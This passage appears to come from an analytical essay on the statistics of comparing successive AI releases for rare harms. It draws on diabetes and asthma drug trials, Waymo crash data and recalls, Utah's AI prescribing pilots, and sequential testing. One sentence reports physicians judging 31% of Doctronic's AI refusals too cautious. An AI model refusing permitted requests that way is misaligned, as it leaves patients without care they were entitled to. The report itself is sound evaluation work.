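The formula counts the harms that reviewers find. If they find only 40% of the dangerous answers from each version, the developer needs two and a half times as many conversations, which takes 25 weeks instead of 10.

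Clustering can increase the required use much more. A user with an unusual illness might ask the same question every day and get the same dangerous answer. If every affected user receives exactly five dangerous answers, 50 harms come from only ten people and are about as informative as ten independent harms, so the developer would need to observe five times as much use. Uneven clusters increase the requirement further, because the multiplier is the average of the squared cluster sizes divided by the average size. If 90% of affected users receive one dangerous answer and the other 10% receive 20, the average is only 2.9, but the required use rises about 14-fold (40.9/2.9). With a margin of 1.25, the comparison would then take nearly three years.

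Tang models clustering by giving each person their own event rate, with κ measuring how widely these rates vary around the average. In his example, patients have one event each on average, κ is 0.5 and the margin is 1.3. The trial needs 343 patients per group, compared with about 230 if events were independent. When everyone is observed for the same time, clustering multiplies the required sample size by 1 plus κ times the expected number of events per person.

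For the assistant, that expected number is tiny, with 50 harms a week among 20 million users. Ordinary differences in risk between users therefore barely change the multiplier, even if some users are ten or a hundred times more at risk than others. Over one week, the multiplier would reach 2 only if κ were about 400,000, as it would be if only 50 particular users were at any risk. The developer should therefore check whether a few users account for many of the harms.

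When counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts, a common correction is to estimate the extra variation and widen the confidence interval accordingly. In Tang's simulations, the test with this correction passed unacceptable treatments 3% to 4% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%, when some patients were observed for much longer than others. A negative binomial model, which includes the variation between people directly, kept the rate close to 2.5%. Some people use a chat assistant much more than others, so its developer should prefer the negative binomial model.

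The comparison could also count each affected user once. *Serious Asthma Events with Fluticasone plus Salmeterol versus Fluticasone Alone* (Stempel et al., 2016) reports 74 serious events in 67 patients, and its main analysis used only each patient's first. This removes clustering within users, but a new version that harmed the same number of users more often would look no worse.

Testing groups of users separately requires observing even more use. In the earlier example, parents asking about small children received 5 of the 50 dangerous answers a week. Testing that group alone would take about 10 weeks with a margin of 2, and 99 weeks with a margin of 1.25. Suppose the developer divided all its users into ten groups that received equal numbers of dangerous answers, and tested each group with a margin of 1.25. For an equally safe version to have an 80% chance of passing all ten tests, the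 developer would need to observe about 10,700 dangerous answers, which would take about four years.

### Trials of diabetes drugs

Drug regulators have asked for large trials for this purpose. In the 2000s, several findings raised fears that some diabetes drugs damaged the heart. One analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone increased the risk of a heart attack by 43%. The FDA responded in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) by asking the makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to rule out an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk, even if there was no sign of a problem.

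The guidance sets two margins. Before approval, the upper 95% confidence bound on the risk ratio must be below 1.8. If it is between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA can still approve the drug, but will generally require a further trial to bring the bound below 1.3. This lets patients have a useful drug while the company collects the rest of the data. At the trials' usual standard of 2.5% error and 90% power, the formula gives 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and 611 for 1.3. For the assistant, collecting the first 122 events would take about two and a half weeks before a full release, and reaching 611 would take about twelve weeks in total.

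The FDA added that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. A small trial could not produce that result, but one with about 480 events could. A developer with plenty of data may need a similar limit on the estimated ratio itself, in addition to the limit on its upper bound.

The guidance greatly increased the amount of evidence collected. An FDA background document (2018) compares three drugs whose development began before the guidance. The original programmes recorded 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events, while later trials of the same drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621. By the formula, even an evenly divided trial with 18 events could reliably rule out only increases of about 4.6 times or more. Schnell, Rydén and colleagues (2016), in *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes*, found that the average number of patients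 per trial had risen more than fivefold.

The next table includes two diabetes trials, Stempel's asthma trial, and the celecoxib trial that Fleming describes. The formula reproduces the planned number of events in all four.

| Trial | Margin | Planned events | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmeterol combination, asthma | 2.0 | 87 | 11,664 |
| Semaglutide, diabetes (SUSTAIN-6) | 1.8 | 122 | 3,297 |
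| Celecoxib, arthritis | 1.33 | 508 | About 14,000 |
| Sitagliptin, diabetes (TECOS) | 1.3 | 611 | About 14,000 |

The TECOS figures come from *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a review of this class of drugs. The asthma trial needed the fewest events but over three times as many patients as SUSTAIN-6, because its investigators expected only 0.75% of patients to have a serious event in six months. The diabetes trials enrolled people at high risk. The FDA had recommended this to get enough events, and because such patients would probably take the drugs. Schnell and colleagues point out that the results may therefore not carry over to ordinary patients. An AI developer would face the same problem if it compared versions only on the most dangerous medical questions.

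Not every company could run a trial large enough for adequate power. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial to assess safety and tolerability during treatment* describes a study of the diabetes drug Cycloset with a margin of 1.5 for cardiovascular events. The investigators expected 103 to 113 events and calculated a power of at least 62%, so a drug that was as safe as placebo could have had up to a 38% chance of failing to meet the margin.

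The results show that a real improvement reduces the number of events needed to rule out an increase in risk. Birker, Meier and Nauck (2022), in *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials*, count 254 events in SUSTAIN-6: 146 on placebo and 108 on semaglutide. The trial was designed to rule out an 80% increase, but the upper bound on the ratio was 0.95, so the data ruled out any increase. In TECOS, where sitagliptin had almost no effect on the risk, getting the upper bound down to about 1.1 took 1,491 events by Birker and colleagues' count, more than twice the number planned.

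These totals combine different events, which has the drawback discussed earlier. Birker and colleagues found that most of the trials could reliably detect a 15% difference in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined. They had much less power for each outcome separately, and the smallest trial could not reliably detect even a 25% difference in strokes or deaths.

By 2020 none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of heart attacks or similar events, and some had found a lower risk. The FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the earlier guidance and its fixed margins. It instead recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug in late-stage trials, plus minimum numbers of older and sicker patients. If a harm never occurred in 4,000 patient-years, the 3/n rule would put its rate below about one in 1,300 patient-years. That much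 exposure is useful for detecting fairly common problems, but it would not show that a rarer harm had stayed at its previous rate.

### Trials of asthma drugs

In the asthma trials, the harm was rarer than the planners had assumed. In Stempel's trial, 67 patients had a serious event instead of the expected 87, which by the formula cut the power from 90% to about 81%. The drug passed anyway, with an estimated ratio of 1.03 and an upper bound of 1.66. To avoid this problem, the chat assistant's developer should plan to stop at a set number of harms and let the number of conversations vary. SUSTAIN-6 had a similar rule, under which the trial would continue until there were at least 122 events and the last patient had completed two years.

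*Combined Analysis of Asthma Safety Trials of Long-Acting β2-Agonists* (Busse et al., 2018) pooled all four trials, which together had 36,010 patients. Each trial was meant to enrol 11,664, but one company stopped its trial early after withdrawing its drug from the US market.

The main aim of the pooled analysis was to compare intubations and deaths. Earlier FDA analyses had suggested that 0.06% of patients would die of asthma within six months, or about 22 deaths. Only two patients died, both on the combined treatment. Including the three intubations, there were five events in only four patients.

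Busse and colleagues observed too few intubations and deaths to support their claim of non-inferiority for these outcomes. With four affected patients and a margin of 2, the trial could pass the exact test only if all four had taken the steroid alone, and at least two had not. At the observed rate of about one event per 7,200 patients, a trial would have needed about 630,000 patients to have 90% power to rule out a doubling of these outcomes.

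## What the driving-mileage arguments showed

This kind of calculation had its most public test with driverless cars, which were compared with human drivers rather than earlier software. Within about ten years, one company could show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the miles those cars drove provide very little evidence about whether its latest software is as safe as the previous version.

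### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Google's test fleet, later Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2016. Human drivers would cause an average of 0.014 deaths over that distance, so a record without deaths was almost no evidence that the cars were safe.

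| What the miles would show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no harm occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the 3/n rule again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. For the second row, a 95% confidence interval around a count of x deaths extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate in each direction. Reducing that to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

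The third row uses the formula n = λ × ((z_α + z_β)/(λ₀ − λ))², where λ₀ is the human rate and λ is the cars' true rate. With a 5% chance of error and 80% power, showing a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles. Accepting 50% power would cut this to 5 billion. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. It would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles, about 500 years for the 11 billion and nearly 10,000 years for the 215 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

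All of these are tests of superiority or precision. Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if people agreed to accept cars slightly worse than human drivers and the cars were in fact better. They don't say how many, but the number can be calculated from their formula. If the test allows a death rate up to 20% above the human rate and the cars' true rate is 20% below it, the gap between the true rate and the limit is twice as wide as in the superiority test, and the requirement falls from 11 billion miles to 2.8 billion. If the cars are only as safe as people, the requirement is 14 billion miles, so the saving comes mostly from the cars being better.

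Their figures are also too low because they treat the human rate as exactly known. Americans do not report every crash. The death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched the human rate when testing began might not match it at the end.

### Objections to the calculation

RAND's estimates of years and centuries are for a fleet of 100 cars. Waymo now has more than 4,000, and its total mileage rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, or about 3.9 million miles a week. At that rate, it would drive RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months. But Waymo has driven most of its miles with paying passengers, so the claim that test-driving cannot establish the death rate before release still holds.

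RAND's headline figures also concern small improvements in the rarest outcome. Showing an 80% reduction in injuries would take only about 8 million miles, by an exact Poisson calculation with RAND's benchmark. Waymo's researchers found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after a similar distance, 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the kinds of crashes that driverless cars have.

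Another objection is that testers can judge a car's safety from injuries without waiting for deaths, because a car that rarely injures anyone will presumably rarely kill anyone either. That is plausible when the injuries and deaths come from the same kind of crash, but less so for a failure that is rare and severe from the start, such as driving at speed into a road crew, which might not be preceded by minor injuries.

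The objection that matters most for software updates came from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) expected the public to demand a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers, which they thought would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate. They argued that if a developer then changed a single line of the planning software, the testing would have to start again, because the change might have introduced a failure that could not have appeared in the first 30 billion miles.

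Their mileage figures are loose. They put human parity at 30 million miles, about a ninth of RAND's figure, because they assumed a death rate about three times as high and left out the factor of 3 in the 3/n rule. Their point about code changes is better, but too strong if taken literally. Engineers often know which situations a change can affect, and a corrected street name on a map does not make a billion miles worthless. But the developer has to show that a change's effects are limited, and the old version's miles are not enough to show it. The effects of a change to a learned driving model are also much harder to confine than those of a change to a map.

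Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues preferred to prove mathematically that a car following certain rules never causes a crash, which still leaves the need to show that the rules are right and that the car sees the road correctly. Other researchers still used mileage but combined it with other evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calculates how many death-free miles would support a claim for an assessor who already has some confidence in the car's engineering.

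Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also complained that a developer could collect easy miles on empty roads. This is a fair criticism of any raw mileage total, and a good benchmark has to correct for how difficult the miles were to drive.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo publishes how many crashes its cars have had in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table covers the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The 95% intervals are based on the Poisson model, with the human rate treated as known.

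| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Any injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Any injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
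| Any injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Any injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87–99%, and no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse than the human benchmark. The last finding applies the no-detected-harm rule to 11 types of crash, so it is weak evidence for the rarer types.

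The expected numbers come from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. This partly answers the complaint about easy miles. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

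The comparison also depends on whether the rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A crash between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while most of Waymo's crashes involve one Waymo car and someone else's. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo uses the crashed-vehicle rate for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing its crashes with the human rate of 1.9 would make its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

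Waymo's least certain correction is for injury crashes that people never report to the police. The company assumes that 32% go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, human drivers would have had about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The assumption somewhat affects the size of the estimated reduction, but Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes with or without it.

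Waymo produced these figures about its own product, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

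IIHS handled the reporting problem by removing minor crashes from the companies' data. During those years companies had to report even very minor incidents, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes that all companies reported on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the crashes they kept. Allowing only for chance, a count of 64 is consistent with a reduction of between about 60% and 76%. This interval leaves out the uncertainty in the researchers' judgements, but to reverse the result they would have had to miss about 140 reportable Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they found.

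The results by city are much less stable. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had just started. In Waymo's own data, San Francisco has a 90% reduction in injury crashes, the largest of the five areas. The IIHS city figures include crashes in which nobody was hurt, which explains part of the difference. For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

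The study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also helps explain the last row of the table. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better software can do less to prevent the second kind of crash.

### Deaths

Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its data include three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three crashes were fatal, not counting any for which it could not obtain a police report.

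At RAND's national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. RAND calculated that it takes 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below the human one, so Waymo's record would fall just short even with no deaths. A single death would raise the upper bound on Waymo's rate to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The national rate is also a rough guide for city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads.

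If Waymo's true death rate were a fifth of the national rate, it would need to drive about 580 million miles to have a better than 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower. At its current pace, it would reach that mileage around the end of 2027.

### Why two releases are harder to compare

Suppose Waymo wants to show that a new software release has not raised the rate of serious-injury crashes by half or more. Waymo has had 3 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about one per 90 million. If the two versions are equally safe, the sample-size formula for comparing them gives about 75 crashes per version for a margin of 1.5, which takes 6.8 billion miles per version. The last column assumes that the two versions equally share a fleet that drives 3.9 million miles a week.

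| Type of crash | Miles per version, margin 2 | Miles per version, margin 1.5 | Time for margin 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 2.3 billion | 6.8 billion | 67 years |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 87 million | 255 million | 2.5 years |
| Any injury | 38 million | 112 million | 13 months |

The figures for serious injuries rest on only three crashes, so the true rate could be almost three times as high. Even at that higher rate, the comparison with a margin of 1.5 would take about 23 years. The required mileage also grows as the crash rate falls. Based on Waymo's data to March 2026, with about the same three crashes in 220.6 million miles, each version would need 5.5 billion miles. Adding three more months of data, apparently without another serious crash, raised the requirement to 6.8 billion.

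Showing that a car is safer than human drivers was far easier. For a car with Waymo's rate of serious crashes, 14 million miles could be enough to show that its rate is below the human one, and Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. Human drivers would have about three serious crashes over that distance, while a car that is 20 times safer would probably have none.

A new version is easier to compare with human drivers than with its predecessor, mostly because the difference is larger. A twentyfold difference is hard to miss, but two successive releases probably differ by a few per cent, and the test has to distinguish "the same" from "50% worse". The human rate also comes from billions of miles, so it adds almost no random error, while the predecessor's rate is as uncertain as the new version's. Finally, harms are scarce because the predecessor is itself safe. If both versions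 crashed as often as human drivers, comparing them would take about 350 million miles each instead of 6.8 billion.

Comparing releases is easier in one respect. Both versions report crashes under the same rules and carry the same sensors, so the comparison doesn't need corrections for unreported crashes, although those corrections were never the main obstacle.

The chat assistant's developer would find the same contrast. If doctors answering the same questions gave dangerous advice 20 times per million conversations and the assistant did so once, about 150,000 conversations would probably be enough to show that the assistant was safer. Showing that a new version is not 1.5 times as dangerous as the old one takes 75 million conversations per version, or 500 times as many.

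A developer's cars could get steadily worse from release to release while every version remained much safer than human drivers. Showing that a version is much safer than people is easier than showing that it is no worse than its predecessor. With the whole fleet on one version, Waymo could check in about 11 weeks that the version's rate of serious crashes was less than half the human rate. That would be useful to know, but a version nine times as dangerous as its predecessor would still be within the limit.

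### Miles from many versions

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many releases of its software, some of them years old. Waymo defends pooling the miles by arguing that splitting them would reduce statistical power, and that researchers studying automatic braking routinely combine systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how Waymo's service as a whole has affected road safety. The company assesses the safety of a new release separately, through an internal review before deploying it.

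An average over many versions can hide a sharp change in the latest one. The 50.7 million miles from April to June 2026 make up 19% of the total. If the reduction in injury crashes had been 82% through March and the crash rate had then doubled, the pooled reduction shown on the website would have fallen only to 79%.

The latest quarter provides almost no information about serious crashes. At the pooled rate, Waymo would expect 0.6 serious crashes in the quarter's 50.7 million miles. A version twice as dangerous would be expected to have 1.1, with about a one in three chance of having none. By the 3/n rule, a quarter with no serious crashes rules out only rates more than five times the pooled one.

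Recent miles count for more in the total because the fleet has grown, so software from 2020 doesn't dominate the average. But growth also changes where the cars drive. On Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A shift in driving from one city to the other could therefore make a new release look better or worse than the last, even if both were equally safe.

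Outside researchers have even less data. In a letter to the US road safety regulator, IIHS (2026) complained of duplicate and inconsistent crash reports and asked that every company be required to report its monthly mileage by location. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which it does voluntarily. The proposed requirement would let researchers calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, but to compare releases they would also need the mileage for each software version, which IIHS did not request.

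### Freeways

A driving record of any length covers only the conditions in which the cars have driven. Waymo extended its driverless service to freeways in 2025, but its comparison with human drivers still covers only ordinary streets, because it has too few freeway miles. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is therefore not direct evidence about safety on freeways.

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists one car that entered a closed zone in Phoenix on April 11, five more on April 19, and seven that drove between cones into active roadworks near San Francisco on May 18. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. Because of the restriction, it could have had little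 evidence from driverless driving that the fix worked before the cars returned.

The problem came back in the autumn, with at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on November 5 and another that, the next day, tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

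Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice on the same day. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

This is all consistent with the crash statistics, because a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone isn't counted as an injury crash, even though the next one might kill a road worker. The incidents also don't show whether the June software was better or worse than what it replaced. There were 13 entries before it and at least eight in the autumn, but nobody outside the company can calculate rates without the freeway mileage for each period.

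Even the count of 13 overstates the evidence. The entries happened on only three days, in groups of one, five and seven. If the cars in each group failed for the same reason, the 13 entries are worth only about two independent ones under the clustering formula. Driverless cars are especially prone to shared failures because they all run the same software, whereas human drivers make different mistakes. A row of cones that confuses one car will probably confuse every other car that passes it that night.

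NHTSA is now reviewing whether another of Waymo's fixes worked. In 2025, Waymo's cars were stopping for school buses and then moving off before the buses had switched off their flashing lights, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo said it had installed corrected software on all its cars by November 17, 2025. NHTSA opened its review a year later, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after November 17, 2025. This is worrying, but it does not prove that the fix failed. The period after the fix was long and the fleet was growing, so a lower rate could still have produced more incidents.

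The freeway problem could also arise for the chat assistant. If the new release can read photographs of prescriptions and the old one could not, there are no earlier conversations of this kind to compare against. Even a perfect comparison on typed questions, passed with a margin of 1.25, would not show how often the assistant misreads a dose from a blurred label.

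## Comparing the two versions in live use

A developer cannot learn everything about a new version before people use it. In live use, the design of the comparison determines how far the developer can trust the rate ratio and how many people use the new version before anyone knows whether it is safe.

### Random assignment

The strongest design randomly assigns each user to one of the two versions and runs both over the same weeks, so that the predecessor's users serve as a concurrent control. If a news story prompts thousands of people to ask the assistant about one drug, or reviewers become stricter, the change affects both groups about equally and barely changes the ratio. Software companies routinely run such comparisons on a small scale before a full release, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes these "canary tests" as a quality gate.

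The developer should randomly assign each user, rather than each conversation, to one of the two versions. Otherwise, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations could carry the effects of one version into conversations with the other.

Randomisation makes the two groups of users alike, but their conversations can still differ. If people use the new version more, or ask it harder questions, the harm rate per conversation can fall while the rate per user rises. The ratio of the per-user rates is still a fair comparison, provided the developer counts everyone in the group it first assigned them to, including those who stop using the new version. Reviewers can bias this ratio if they know which version wrote an answer.

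The design's drawback is that it exposes people to an unproven system. With an equal split and a margin of 1.25, the new version would handle about 248 million conversations over ten weeks. If it gave dangerous answers twice as often as its predecessor, it would give about 248 extra ones. But a full release over the same ten weeks would lead to about 500 extra, and without a control group the developer might not notice the increase.

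### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and raises the share in steps. The release is still a randomised experiment if the developer chooses these users at random and keeps the rest on the predecessor, but not if the first users are volunteers, employees or residents of one country.

Adding up the counts from all stages can also bias the ratio. Suppose 1% of users have the new version in the first week and 50% in the second, and the two versions are equally safe. In the second week, a news story doubles the rate of dangerous answers from both. The new version has most of its conversations in that week, so the pooled ratio is about 1.5. The developer can avoid this by comparing the versions within each stage and then combining the results.

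Early stages can catch gross failures but provide little evidence about rare harms. At 1% of traffic, the assistant's new version has half a million conversations a week. Even if it caused harm at twice its predecessor's rate, it would cause only one harm a week on average.

Utah is running a staged release of this kind in medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the first stage covers 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, and the second covers up to 500 and lasts at least eight. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

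The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of physician oversight. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. In the second, the system prescribes on its own and physicians review its decisions afterwards. In the third, they review a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. The system must never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks or escalates patients such as minors and pregnant women.

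These stages limit the damage well, but they can't measure a rare harm. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 55% chance of treating 600 patients without seriously harming any. In the first stage, an absence of injuries is also weak evidence of the AI's safety, because two doctors have checked every prescription. The agreement rate is more informative, although doctors who see the AI's proposal first may be inclined to accept it. With 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 92% would have an 18% chance of reaching 95%.

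The agreement rate also depends on how it is counted. Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second physician looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The system would meet a 95% target like Nolla's only by the second measure. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own, though the state has started an independent review.

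The physicians also judged 31% of the AI's refusals to be too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would be sensible, but it would create a new version, and the reviews of the old version would be weaker evidence about the new one's mistakes.

Utah has since tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. Originally, the pilot could move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications has to reach 250 separately, so the system can't qualify for the other groups through a long record with common, easy drugs.

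### Running the new version unseen

A developer can also run the new version in shadow mode, sending live questions to both versions but showing users only the predecessor's answers. Because both versions get the same questions, a difference in their harm rates can't come from one version getting harder tasks.

Running both versions on every conversation also shortens the comparison from ten weeks to five, because each version answers all 50 million conversations a week instead of half of them. If the two versions make half of their dangerous mistakes in the same conversations, the time roughly halves again, because those shared mistakes cancel out of the comparison. The main cost is computing, since the developer pays for two answers each time instead of one.

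In shadow mode, users never see the new version's answers, so they can't react to them. Shadow mode can compare the two versions' next answers at any point in a conversation, but the predecessor wrote all the earlier ones. If the new version tends to agree a little more with an anxious user at every turn, the harm might appear only after ten of its own answers. Shadow mode also can't show whether people would ask the new version riskier questions, or what would happen if an AI agent actually sent an email or placed an order. Finding no increase in harm is a good reason to begin a randomised test, but it doesn't replace one.

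### Before and after

The weakest design is to replace the predecessor for everyone and compare the harm rates before and after. This avoids running two systems in parallel, but it exposes all users to the new version at once and cannot separate the new version's effect from other changes over the period. If reviewers caught 70% of dangerous answers last month and catch 90% this month, an unchanged assistant will appear 29% more dangerous, which exceeds the 25% increase that a margin of 1.25 allows. A fall in the share caught can likewise hide a real increase in harm.

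Vaccine researchers found this out when they built the rapid monitoring programme of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US system based on patients' health records. In a trial run, they compared an old whooping cough vaccine with a newer one. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes their "consternation" when the old vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures, the opposite of what they expected from earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had changed a lot over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

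Statisticians can adjust for some of these changes. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes using a model to predict each case's risk, so that a run of unusually risky cases doesn't look like a failing product. The assistant's developer could adjust for topic, language and age in a similar way, but only if it had recorded them and knew they mattered.

OpenAI's figures for its October 2025 update to GPT-5 appear to come from a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI compared recent live traffic with the version released in August, and does not describe a group that stayed on the old version. The table shows its live estimates beside its results from automated tests on difficult conversations, with the test scores converted into reductions in undesired answers.

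| Type of conversation | Weekly users | Messages | Reduction in live use | Reduction in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 94% |

OpenAI had also added crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks, and a system that sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI attributes the live reduction for suicide and self-harm to these safeguards and the new model together, so that figure doesn't show how much the model itself contributed.

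The improvement is probably real, because a change in measurement alone would have to miss about two-thirds of the bad answers to produce a 65% drop. The same method could not show that an update was at most 25% worse.

Combining such figures can also give a different result from a direct comparison. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further 65% cut would bring the total reduction to 74%, far more than the 39% from the clinicians' direct comparison with GPT-4o.

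### Looking at the data as they arrive

A developer with a possibly dangerous version in use will not, and should not, wait ten weeks to look at the results. But an ordinary test limits the chance of a false result to 5% only if the developer looks once, at a time fixed in advance. Each further look is another chance for a random run of harms to cross the threshold. The chance of at least one false result rises to about 13% with five equally spaced looks, about 17% with ten and about 21% with 20, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

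Repeated checks can lead a developer using the no-detected-harm rule to roll back safe versions. The error is worse under the non-inferiority rule, where a developer who checks ten times and releases at the first pass has a 17% chance of releasing a version whose harm rate exceeds its predecessor's by the full margin, an increase the test is meant to rule out.

Sequential tests solve this by setting limits that hold at every look. The simplest such test for two streams of harms reuses the coin-toss argument. If the new version has a share w of the traffic and the true rate ratio is r, each harm comes from the new version with probability wr/(wr + 1 − w). With equal traffic, this probability is one half if the versions are equally safe and two-thirds if the new one causes harm at twice the rate.

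The developer keeps a score, which starts at 1. After each harm, it multiplies the score by the probability that the harm would come from the version that caused it if the risk has doubled, divided by the same probability if the risk is unchanged. The score is multiplied by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, after a harm from the new version and by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3, after a harm from the predecessor.

If the versions are equally safe, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair game. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often the developer checks. If the new version is safer, the chance is even lower.

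The calculation doesn't require the harm rate to stay constant. If a news story doubles the rate for a day, harms arrive faster, but the share that comes from each version doesn't change. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* builds its tests for this situation, in which the rate of events varies with traffic but the ratio between the versions' rates is constant. The method also works during a staged release if the developer uses the value of w at the time of each harm. It assumes that harms are independent, so five dangerous answers to the same person should count as one.

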